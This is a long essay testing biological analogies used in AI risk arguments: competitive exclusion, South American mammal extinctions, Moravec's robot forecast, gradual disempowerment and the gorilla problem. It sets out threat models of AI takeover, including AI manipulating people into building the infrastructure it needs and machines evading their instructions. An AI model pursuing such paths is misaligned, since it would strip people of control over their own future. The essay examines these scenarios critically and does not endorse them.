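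Gause's figures fit the equations. He estimated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*. Multiplying 1.64 by 64, the carrying capacity of *P. caudatum*, gives 105, the carrying capacity of *P. aurelia*, and the reverse calculation also balances. In effect, he treated the two species as complete competitors, with neither having an advantage once food ran short. Faster regrowth after each daily removal was then enough for one species to win, as in Hardin's bank.

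### How a rule about shared needs became a ranking

Hardin chose his wording partly because it seemed "brutal and dogmatic", which he thought would make people face the principle's implications. He also quoted an earlier passage of his own that predicted "rapid extermination of the less successful species". There, "less successful" meant breeding slightly more slowly on a shared supply, but out of context the phrase sounds like a law that superior species eliminate inferior ones.

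Darwin had similarly written that improved forms tend to exterminate their nearest relatives, and that new breeds of cattle replace "older and inferior kinds". But he expected competition to be most severe between forms with similar habits and bodies, so his claim was also about overlap. David Lack, the British ornithologist who did most to spread the principle, wrote that if two bird species had all the same requirements, one "should eliminate the other completely". He was trying to explain why several species of finch lived on the same Galápagos islands, and concluded that something must keep them from competing effectively.

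The short version of competitive exclusion, "the superior species eliminates the inferior", omits the condition that the two species share a niche, and it turns a small difference in breeding into a general ranking of species. It also suggests that one species kills the other, whereas in the original mechanism the losing species dies out because it doesn't breed fast enough to replace its losses. Moravec relies on a similar generalisation when he compares robots with South America's ancient extinctions.

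Hardin also applied the principle to business, where he thought unrestrained competition would leave only one victor. But he listed ways in which people avoid that result. Firms form cartels, governments pass laws against monopolies, and a seller can offer a slightly different product, the commercial equivalent of finding another niche. He also denied that the principle means nature is always "red in tooth and claw".

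One of the experiments he cited makes it hard to rank species as better or worse competitors. For more than a decade, Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but the winner varied even when Park held the conditions as steady as he could, so an observer could have called the survivors superior only after seeing the result.

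### Plankton, birds and the dispute over evidence

A year after Hardin's paper, *The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) described a case where the principle seemed to fail. Dozens of species of microscopic algae live together in the upper water of lakes and seas. They all need light, carbon dioxide and mostly the same minerals, and the water offers few separate places to live. In summer, nutrients are so scarce that competition should be severe. The principle implies that only one species should remain.

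Hutchinson offered several explanations, the most important being that conditions may not stay steady long enough for exclusion to finish. If the seasons change first, the advantage may pass to another species before any has died out. He thought this applied especially to organisms with generations of days or weeks, including plankton and many insects. He noticed that the principle's main supporters worked in laboratories or studied birds and mammals, while its main critics studied insects in the field, so each group may have been right about the animals it studied.

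Constant change could not fully explain how the species coexisted, because chance would then occasionally eliminate some of them, and fossils in the mud of one Connecticut pond showed the same algae living together for very long periods. Hutchinson therefore added other possible explanations. A predator may keep down the numbers of the stronger competitor. Some algae need vitamins that others produce in excess, so an efficient species may depend on a less efficient one. Including this kind of help in the equations only requires changing the sign of a competition coefficient, so that it represents benefit instead of harm.

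Harsh physical conditions in the Arctic can also outweigh competition. Savile (1960) reported in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* that related plants with extremely similar requirements often grew together there, almost at random.

Hutchinson kept the principle. He called it "analytically true", meaning that it follows from its assumptions, and used it to look for the assumption that had failed. Hardin likewise wrote that when two similar species coexist, ecologists keep the principle and look for a difference they had missed. He admitted that this looks circular and compared the principle with Newton's first law of motion, which nobody can test in isolation because no object is free of outside forces. The defence is reasonable, but forecasters cannot use the principle to determine in advance whether two real populations are complete competitors.

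Ecologists had a similar argument about whether competition explains where species live. In 1975 Jared Diamond reported that certain pairs of bird species near New Guinea never shared an island, and he attributed much of this to competition. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that some such pairs would turn up even if birds had settled the islands at random. Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected that the random comparison already included the effects of competition, since it started from the numbers of birds that competition had left. The dispute led ecologists to do more field experiments, in which they remove one species and watch the other. Thomas Schoener reviewed more than 150 of these in 1983 and found some competition in about 90% of the studies. Competition between species is therefore common, but most of these experiments recorded slower growth or smaller numbers rather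 than extinction.

### Chesson's account of coexistence

The ecologist Peter Chesson separated two questions that the phrase "superior competitor" conflates: how large one species' advantage is, and how much the two species' needs overlap. *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* (2022) summarises the distinction. Equalizing mechanisms reduce the advantage, while stabilizing mechanisms strengthen the differences between niches, so that each species limits its own growth more than the other's.

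Ecologists write the overlap as ρ and the ratio of the two species' competitive abilities as κ₁/κ₂. The species coexist if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

In the equations above, ρ is the square root of αβ, and κ₁/κ₂ is K₁/K₂ multiplied by the square root of β/α. In both cases of the earlier example, species 1 has the same advantage, a κ₁/κ₂ ratio of 1.25. With coefficients of 0.5, the overlap ρ is 0.5, and the species can coexist at any ratio between 0.5 and 2. With coefficients of 0.9, they can coexist only if the ratio is between 0.9 and about 1.11, so species 1 drives out species 2.

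*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) explains that reducing the advantage is not enough to make coexistence stable, because the outcome still depends on how strongly each species competes with itself and with the other. The formula can also tell us only so much about a real ecosystem, such as a lake with fifty kinds of algae, where there is no single overlap or advantage. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) warns that the scheme works only in models like Lotka and Volterra's, and that some critics think the two kinds of mechanism depend on each other.

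### Mutualism and facilitation

The mid-century account also largely left out species that help each other. Ecologists call it mutualism when both species benefit, and facilitation when one improves conditions for another. Neither is rare. Animals pollinate nearly nine in ten flowering plant species, and most land plants trade sugar for minerals with fungi on their roots.

The same neighbours can help a plant in one place and compete with it in another. Ragan Callaway and colleagues tested this in 2002 by removing the neighbours of 115 plant species on mountains around the world. Low on the slopes, the plants generally grew better without neighbours, but higher up, where cold and wind were the greater danger, they generally did worse. Savile's Arctic plants lived under similar stress.

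Mutualism can still break down. Plants in soil already rich in phosphorus often send less sugar to their fungi because they no longer need the help. Each partner benefits from supporting the other as long as it gets something it cannot get more easily elsewhere.

### What has caused extinctions

If superior competitors regularly eliminated inferior ones, competition should appear often as a cause in the records of extinct species. It appears much less often than hunting, habitat destruction, and the arrival of foreign predators and diseases.

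In 2022, Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues compared the causes of recent biodiversity loss worldwide. They ranked changes in land and sea use first, above all the spread of farming, and direct exploitation such as hunting, fishing and logging second. Invasive species, which people have moved to new places where they spread and do harm, have played a larger part in complete extinctions than in this recent loss. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, reported in 2023 that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. About 90% of the extinctions it attributed mainly to invasive species happened on islands. In 2025, Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 extinctions since about 1500 and also found that invasive species on islands had caused many of them. They identified habitat destruction as the main threat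 to species today.

Most of the best-known invasive species are not competitors. Tim Doherty and colleagues linked thirty species of predatory mammal, mainly cats and rats, to 142 extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles, 58% of modern extinctions in those groups. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds by eating them, and mosquitoes carried malaria to Hawaiian birds that had no resistance to it. Island animals were vulnerable because many had evolved without such predators or diseases and had nowhere else to go.

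Plants offer a better test of competition, since invading plants rarely eat or infect the natives. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines counted 2,069 foreign plant species established in New Zealand, roughly as many as the native species. Only three native plants had died out, so the number of plant species there had almost doubled. Exclusion can take centuries, though, and Sax and Gaines took seriously the possibility that more natives would die out.

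Disease can let one species replace another without being better at finding food, and it plays a part even in a textbook example of exclusion. The University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1*, a chapter on mathematical biology, uses the Lotka-Volterra equations to explain how grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels across much of Britain, but adds that squirrelpox virus plays a significant role. Grey squirrels carry the virus and usually stay healthy, while red squirrels usually die of it.

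These figures leave out cases that matter for arguments about AI. When people clear a forest for soybeans, ecologists record habitat loss rather than competition, even though people took land that the forest's animals also needed. If such cases count as competition for space, a more capable species has displaced others on an enormous scale, mostly without wishing them any harm. The records refute the idea that superior species generally eliminate inferior ones, but they do not show that other species are safe beside one that can rebuild the landscape for its own purposes.

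### The Noema essay on AI and extinction

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, have used the revised biology against fears of AI. Writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, observe that discussions of the danger often assume that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. Their reply runs roughly as follows:

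1. Intelligence does not decide which species survive. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, spreading land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.
2. One species causes another's extinction by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consuming it, or by altering its environment.
3. AI does none of these things at present. People supply its energy, materials and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate.
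4. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise that it depends on people and try to preserve them. Mutualism is therefore far more likely than competition.
5. AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and much else ran automatically. That would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

They conclude that extinction caused by a rogue AI is very unlikely, though not impossible, and should not be a global priority.

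The first point refutes the old rule that superior species eliminate inferior ones, so arguments can no longer rely on it. Richards and colleagues overstate the case a little when they write that they know of no nonhuman species that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. Cats have eliminated island lizards and birds, and are arguably more intelligent than their prey, although people brought the cats. This exception does not restore the old rule, because the cats succeeded as predators on islands, not by winning a contest in intelligence.

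The dependence test also works in the other direction. If the superior-species premise is removed, the second point still lists three ways one population can end another, none of which requires hostility, a wish to dominate or even a mind. The Devonian plants are the clearest example, because they killed by changing the air as a by-product of growth. Yet Richards and colleagues imagine that AI might become dangerous by deciding that people are "superfluous or a drain on resources". By their own account of extinction, no such decision is necessary. Automated industry that kept expanding for some unrelated purpose could take land, water and energy that people need, much as farmers have taken them from wildlife.

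So the reassurance has to come from the last three points, which are about engineering and economics. The third is a strong objection to the idea that today's systems could suddenly cause human extinction, since data centres would stop working without the people who maintain the power supply. But it applies only to the present, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge when they write that AI depends on us "for now". It also leaves out misuse, which they discuss separately and consider a real danger.

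The fourth point is weaker than it seems, because mutualism rules out extinction while it lasts but does not rule out an AI takeover. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep those who run the mines and power stations, but not necessarily everyone else, and it has no particular reason to leave any of them in charge. Butler described an arrangement like this, in which machines ruled people kindly. As with the plants and their fungi, the mutualism may also end when one side can get what it needs elsewhere.

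That leaves the chance to intervene before the economy becomes fully automatic. Richards and colleagues are right that full automation would take many separate advances, including in robotics, which they thought was progressing much more slowly than software. They also consider the objection that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. In response, they propose tackling existing manipulation, such as phishing, and teaching people more about AI. Those measures would help against human scammers but would offer little protection against the superintelligence assumed in the essay for the sake of argument. Companies usually automate mines and chip factories to save money, and Richards and colleagues do not explain what would make people stop at one of these steps.

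## The South American extinctions as a forecast of human displacement by robots

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who helped set up the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, explicitly assumed that superior species eliminate inferior ones. In his book *Robot* (1999), he predicted what robots would do to people in a free market by describing what happened to the marsupials of South America. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in full in his Wired article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) and called it "a textbook dystopia".

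Moravec's argument has six steps:

1. Biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors".
2. South America is an example. Marsupials lived there until the isthmus of Panama rose and let in placental mammals from the north, whose metabolism, reproduction and nervous systems worked slightly better. Within a few thousand years, the newcomers had eliminated almost all the marsupials.
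3. Robots will be superior to people.
4. In a completely free market, robots would therefore affect people as the northern mammals affected the southern ones.
5. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and so drive up the prices of these things until people could not pay them.
6. People who cannot afford the necessities of life die out.

Moravec concluded that humans "would be squeezed out of existence". He allowed for some "breathing room", because real markets are not completely free. He thought governments could tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

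His confidence that robots would "surely" have this effect comes from the biology in steps 1, 2 and 4, and the economics in steps 5 and 6 explains how it would happen.

### The Great American Biotic Interchange

For most of the last 65 million years, sea separated South America from North America, and southern mammals evolved largely on their own. Biologists call the later exchange of animals and plants between the continents the Great American Biotic Interchange.

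Moravec wrote that the southern mammals included pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. The tiger comparison is fair for *Thylacosmilus*, a sabre-toothed predator that weighed nearly 120 kilograms and belonged to the sparassodonts, a group of meat-eaters closely related to living marsupials. But the southern animals that most resembled deer were placentals, as were the sloths, armadillos, monkeys and rodents. Marsupial reproduction therefore cannot explain any losses among these animals.

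The exchange also took far longer than a few thousand years. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, collected 325 records of dispersal from 87 studies. They concluded that species crossed occasionally from 23 million years ago and continuously from about 15 million years ago, long before the land bridge was completed roughly three million years ago. The earliest date is doubtful because, when a study named only a geological epoch, they entered the epoch's beginning and end as two records, and the Miocene began 23 million years ago. Individual fossils give a safer minimum. *In the Wake of Invasion*, a study of South American rodents, dates the first ground sloths in North America to about nine million years ago and the first member of the raccoon family in South America to about 7.3 million years ago.

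The review also found that crossings became more frequent as the climate cooled, especially in the last few million years. Cooling may have opened routes through Central America by replacing forest with savannah. But younger rocks tend to preserve more fossils, which could explain part of the trend.

### The southern predators and their supposed rivals

The sparassodonts are the best candidates for Moravec's story, because they died out and northern meat-eaters took over their way of life. From 1950 onwards, the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that carnivorans, the placental order that includes cats, dogs, bears, weasels and raccoons, had outcompeted them. Other palaeontologists began to question this view in the late 1970s, so Moravec was repeating a well-known theory that specialists already disputed.

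Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011), in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, worked out what the fossils should show if the theory was right. Sparassodonts and carnivorans of similar size and diet should have lived in the same places at the same time. One group should have declined as the other spread, without a change in climate or vegetation that could explain it. The researchers counted the known species from each period and estimated their body weights. They inferred diet from the teeth, since animals that eat mostly meat have little grinding surface on their molars.

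In the counts, the sparassodonts began to decline at about the time the first carnivorans appeared, which fits the theory, but the two groups had different diets. About nine in ten sparassodont species lived mainly on meat, while those carnivorans were small omnivores from the raccoon family, later joined by a large, bear-like relative. The sparassodonts do not overlap in the known fossil record with the carnivorans most like them. The last small sparassodont is about 800,000 years older than the first small meat-eating carnivoran, a relative of the weasel. A gap of 1.2 to 2 million years separates *Thylacosmilus* from *Smilodon*, the sabre-toothed cat that came from the north.

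An incomplete fossil record could hide an overlap. Prevosti and colleagues found more species in periods with more fossil sites. Most of the sites are also in Patagonia, in the far south, until about the time the first carnivorans arrived, and in other regions after that. The researchers still think the gap between the large predators is real, because collectors have searched the rocks that contain the last sparassodonts for more than a century without finding a cat fossil.

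A decade later, Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, estimated how quickly sparassodont species had formed and died out, using 352 specimens of 66 species and a statistical method that allows for missing fossils. Extinctions began to outpace new species about 17 million years ago, some ten million years before the first carnivorans arrived, and the extinction rate did not rise when they did. The rates were associated with the variety of prey, temperature, carbon dioxide, sea level and the rise of the Andes, which dried out much of the continent, but not with the number of carnivoran species. These are correlations, and a colder climate may have harmed both predators and prey. New sparassodont species also formed more slowly when more sparassodont species already existed, which may be a sign of competition among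 them.

*No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which two apparent rivals, the sabre-tooths *Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon*, had lived. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), *Thylacosmilus* scored 0.10 with one species of *Smilodon* and 0.34 with another, but the ​second has left no known fossils in Argentina, where *Thylacosmilus* lived. This is the weakest of the three tests because it used only 12, 10 and 6 fossils of the three species, and because animals that prefer different climates can still meet where their ranges touch.

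Competition of the kind Simpson imagined does occur elsewhere. In Australia, introduced cats and foxes eat native marsupial predators and compete with them, and the native populations grow where people remove the cats and foxes. The South American evidence counts against competition as the explanation for the sparassodonts' extinction, but it does not show that placental predators are harmless to marsupials.

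### Southern mammals that died out, stayed or moved north

Northern mammals eventually did better in the south than southern mammals did in the north. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, analysed nearly 20,000 fossil records to find out why. After correcting for uneven collecting, they found that mammals had crossed at similar rates in both directions, and that the newcomers in the south had not diversified significantly faster than those in the north. But between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, native genera (groups of closely related species) died out almost twice as fast in South America as in North America. The number of native southern genera fell by 52%, so fewer were left to move north when the exchange reached its peak.

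The cause of these extinctions is uncertain. Southern South America was becoming colder and drier, and a meteorite struck the plains of Argentina shortly before many species there disappeared. Carrillo and colleagues consider predation a more plausible cause than competition for the extinction of the native hoofed mammals, because these animals had evolved without placental carnivores. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar 2020), Carrillo added that immigrant animals might have brought parasites or diseases, and he called the story that southern mammals were less competitive "oversimplified".

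Many southern mammals survived, and some prospered in the north. During the ice ages, North America had nine genera of sloths and their relatives, and five of armadillos and their relatives. Carrillo and colleagues report that 45% of South America's living mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, so more than half do not. In Panama, the share of mammals with southern origins has risen from 5% in the early Miocene to 57% today. Marsupials survived too. More than a hundred species of opossum live in Latin America, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

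Moravec's second premise is therefore wrong about which animals lived in South America, how long the change took and how many survived. The tests have also failed to find the competition between predators that it assumes. The weaker premise that newcomers sometimes eliminate residents still holds, especially for residents that have never encountered such predators or diseases.

### The argument without the marsupials

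With that weaker premise, Moravec's fourth step no longer follows from the first three. Robots might still displace people, but their superiority alone would not determine whether they do. Steps 5 and 6, however, do not depend on the fossil evidence. They describe robot industries competing with one another and people suffering from the resulting prices, much as wildlife suffers when farmers compete for land.

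Moravec had made an economic case earlier, without the marsupials, in *The Age of Robots* (1993). There he covered the near future under the same heading he later used in *Robot*, and already expected robots to take over almost all human work. In 1993 he thought that food and manufactured goods would become extremely cheap, but that people might be unable to buy them because they had lost their wages. In *Robot*, by contrast, people cannot live because basic resources have become too expensive. Both could happen at once.

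Suppose a person needs half a hectare of land for food and housing, ten megawatt-hours of electricity and some manufactured goods each year. Robots then become available that can do the person's job for $6,000 a year, so no employer will pay a person more than that. Automated factories make goods much cheaper, but companies can earn $20,000 a year from a hectare covered with solar panels or data centres, so farmers and tenants have to match that amount to rent the land.

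| Dollars per year | Before robots | After robots |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for half a hectare | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Electricity | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Manufactured goods | 5,000 | 500 |
| Total cost of subsistence | 8,000 | 13,500 |
| Highest wage on offer | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Left over for a tenant | 22,000 | −7,500 |
| Left over for someone who owns the half hectare | 24,000 | 2,500 |

The tenant cannot survive on wages, even though the economy produces more than before and nobody has attacked anyone. Something similar has happened without robots. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943 killed so many rural labourers mainly because the price of rice had risen far beyond their wages. Critics reply that rice was scarcer than Sen believed.

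### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people will always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. Under this principle, which David Ricardo explained in 1817, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can produce 100 designs or give 50 haircuts, while a person can produce one design or give five haircuts. For each haircut, the robot gives up two designs, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. Both therefore gain if the person cuts hair in exchange for designs, at any rate between a fifth of a design and two designs per haircut.

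In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith argued that computing power will always be limited, so it will be more profitable to save it for the tasks where AI has the greatest advantage and leave the rest to people.

The principle implies that there is always some wage at which it makes sense to hire a person, but that wage may be too low to live on. In the example, the robot can give five haircuts in six minutes, as many as a person gives in an hour. Nobody will pay a person more for that hour than six minutes of robot time would cost. As robots become cheaper, this limit on the person's wage falls, but the person still needs the same amount of food.

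The economic historian Gregory Clark described the same problem for horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). England had more than three million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. All of them could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Smith accepts that AI could harm people in this way by using up too much energy, and suggests that governments could limit its share.

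Predictions from economic models of full automation depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider the transition to AI that can do every task people can. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If machines eventually master every task, wages collapse, and a shortage of resources that nobody can produce, such as land, can make the fall worse. Pascual Restrepo assumes in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of total income approaches zero.

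A tiny share of an enormous economy could provide a good living, so Restrepo's result does not by itself imply poverty. Matthew Barnett of the research institute Epoch AI argued in 2025 that wages could still fall below subsistence. He added that people might then live well on investments or government payments.

### Who owns the robots and the land

Barnett's qualification exposes the weak point in Moravec's sixth step, which is that his conclusion holds only for people who have little to sell except their labour. Landowners gain from the same price rises that ruin tenants. In the table, the person who owns half a hectare still gets by, and someone with another half hectare to let would collect $10,000 a year for it.

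In 1993 Moravec pointed out that companies can replace their workers but not their shareholders, who would go on collecting dividends after total automation. He compared these shareholders to feudal lords, with robots as the serfs, and expected the majority to vote for a different system. One option was the engineer James Albus's proposal to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Another was to pay pensions out of taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". Moravec cited Kuwait and other Gulf states that share their oil wealth with their citizens as evidence that people could live well without working.

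These schemes work only as long as people can enforce their property rights and collect the taxes. Moravec relied on human voters and on laws written into the robot companies' software. Yet in the same article he predicted that these companies would study human psychology to sell their products, and would steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He did not explain why companies that could do this to their customers would not also influence how they vote.

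### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any sudden leap in AI ability or any machine conspiracy. By disempowerment they mean that people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in a meaningful way. In outline, they reason like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that these systems need human work and thought to function.
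2. If AI replaces most of that work, the systems no longer need people. Voting and buying also lose force, because people without wages have less to spend and workers without jobs cannot strike.
3. Competition makes it hard to refuse. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to companies that hand decisions to AI.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
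5. People may therefore lose their influence permanently, and in the worst case their means of survival.

The argument starts from the present economy. Labour receives about 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so the economy is mostly people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even become richer, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. The outbidding is also Moravec's fifth step, and it doesn't depend on any claim about what superior species do to inferior ones. The third premise does involve competition, but between companies under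 commercial pressure.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which capable AI comes into widespread use and people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford to survive. It classifies the danger as unintentional and recommends ensuring that people's economic needs are met.

Moravec would have replied that people could live on pensions. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' labour has little reason to represent them. The Gulf states that Moravec admired provide evidence for both views. Their governments have kept their citizens comfortable without depending on their taxes, but have mostly given them little say in how they are ruled. Even if people receive pensions, they may have no way to insist that the payments continue.

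Joy's essay in Wired contains an earlier version of the same fear. It quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski predicted that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide", or that if people did keep control, a small elite would hold it and would not need anyone else's work. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane, but he avoided the genetic fallacy of rejecting an argument because of its source, which would have been very tempting. He admitted to seeing some merit in the reasoning and felt obliged to confront it.

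*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence, but those losses might interrupt the progress. Millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time and might use them to restrict AI. Companies might also invest less if their customers ran out of money, a problem Moravec illustrated in 1993 with warehouses full of goods nobody could buy. Kulveit and colleagues answer the political objection by arguing that companies and states would be under pressure to continue, and that AI could make it harder for people to organise. The history of South American mammals cannot show which of these forces would prove stronger, because that depends on politics and economics.

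### Peaceful robots and welcome successors

Moravec expected robots to be contented servants, though the marsupial passage read alone might suggest that he predicted war between people and machines. He wrote in 1993 that enslaving people takes force because they inherit needs and motives of their own, but that engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving. He thought that even the independent machines of the distant future would settle most conflicts through compromises and mergers. He expected little warfare among robots because, as he told Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces."

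Moravec did not think human control would last, however. When Platt suggested that robot companies would look for loopholes in their instructions, Moravec conceded the system was unstable and everything would depend on how people designed it. He also expected companies to move some research into space, away from taxes and regulations. If one of them went bankrupt, its machines would carry on without supervision, competing for materials and sunlight and improving rapidly in the completely free market that governments had prevented on Earth. Eventually they would want the Earth as well, and Moravec thought humanity would not survive for long, though the takeover would be "swift and painless".

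Moravec did not see this as a tragedy. He told Platt that robots would be "a continuation of us", and that their arrival would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. Whether people should accept machines as their heirs is a question of values, which neither palaeontology nor economics can answer. But the idea of inheritance fits badly with the comparison in *Robot*, because the cats that later hunted in South America were not descended from the sparassodonts.

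## Gorillas, Neanderthals and Aztecs: arguments from what stronger groups did to weaker ones

Moravec chose an extinction that began long before there were people, and palaeontologists still disagree about its causes. Other writers on AI use examples from human history and the present. People today largely decide whether gorillas survive. Early modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, and a few hundred Spaniards set out to conquer the Aztec empire and succeeded. In all three comparisons, AI corresponds to the stronger side and people to the weaker one.

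### The gorilla problem

The gorilla problem, which the University of California, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell named in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Five years before Russell's book, Nick Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas depends more on people than on gorillas, as Cocke (2026) notes in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*. Russell explained the problem again on a podcast, in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

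Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety, calls a fuller version the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the mental work people can. The argument has four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than they are.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
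3. By default, the goals will be misaligned, meaning that they will differ from what people want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second.

Gorillas depend on people, for better and for worse. About 250 mountain gorillas lived in the Virunga mountains of central Africa in 1981. Rangers, vets and money from tourists have since helped the subspecies recover, and a 2018 count put its total population at just over a thousand. Andrew Plumptre and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the number of Grauer's gorillas, a neighbouring subspecies, had fallen from about 17,000 to 3,800 in twenty years, though a later survey put it nearer 6,800. The decline was a side effect of civil war, which had filled their forests with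 armed men and with miners, some of them digging for an ore used in mobile phones. Both groups shot gorillas for meat.

The link between intelligence and power is not simple. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate mainly because of knowledge that groups accumulate over generations. His examples include European explorers who were as clever as anyone else but starved in places where local people ate well.

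Organised societies, with their inherited tools and skills, therefore came to decide what happened to gorillas. This corrects the idea that the cleverer animal automatically rules, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because AI systems learn from the same accumulated knowledge. Russell doesn't treat intelligence as a single quantity either. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) points out that a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence.

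Criticism of the short form of the argument is fair. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) objects that the gorilla comparison gives listeners "a picture of helplessness" without establishing which abilities would put people in that position, or how those abilities would become power over people who resist. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith partly agrees. He reduces the second-species argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, "That's scary". He likes it as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight logic". The premise assumes that AIs would have more power than people, which is the claim Brock wants to see argued.

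Without the gorillas, the argument looks like this:

1. AI systems will be far better than people at the activities by which people control the world, such as planning, inventing and organising.
2. They will pursue aims that require using the world in ways that conflict with human needs.
3. When two parties want to use the same things in conflicting ways, the far more capable one usually gets its way.

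If all three premises hold, people's future depends on the AI systems' goals. The argument requires unequal capability and a conflict over how to use the world, but not a war or AIs that resemble killer apes. Russell takes power to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. This makes the third premise nearly true by definition, and the gorilla example only illustrates it.

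These cases do not support the second premise. Gorillas never chose what people would want, whereas engineers can at least try to choose an AI's goals. Russell expects a conflict because he thinks engineers will do this badly. He argues that people cannwrite down everything they care about, and that a capable machine will pursue whatever they did write down. He adds that the machine need not become conscious or invent aims of its own. Ngo argues that many training environments reward systems for pursuing goals, and that some of those goals may turn out larger in scope than anyone intended. He concedes that this part of his case may lean too heavily on anthropomorphism. But he thinks forecasters cannot avoid asking what will motivate an AI, since humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as through intelligence. Evolution gave people that drive, so forecasters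 have to explain what else could give it to an AI.

### Mammoths, moa and ground sloths

Gorillas are among the large mammals that survived the last 50,000 years. In a 2024 review, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted at least 161 species of large mammal that died out in that time. Of 57 species of plant-eater that weighed over a tonne, 11 are left. In the 1960s the American geoscientist Paul Martin proposed that human hunters were responsible, but many archaeologists blamed the changing climate at the end of the last ice age.

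Martin's harsh story has held up better than most from its period. The large animals disappeared at different times on different continents, usually after people arrived. Most had survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside human hunters, lost the fewest. The clearest case is New Zealand, which Polynesians settled around 1300. Its nine species of moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms, died out within about two centuries. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that fewer than 2,000 people lived there at the time.

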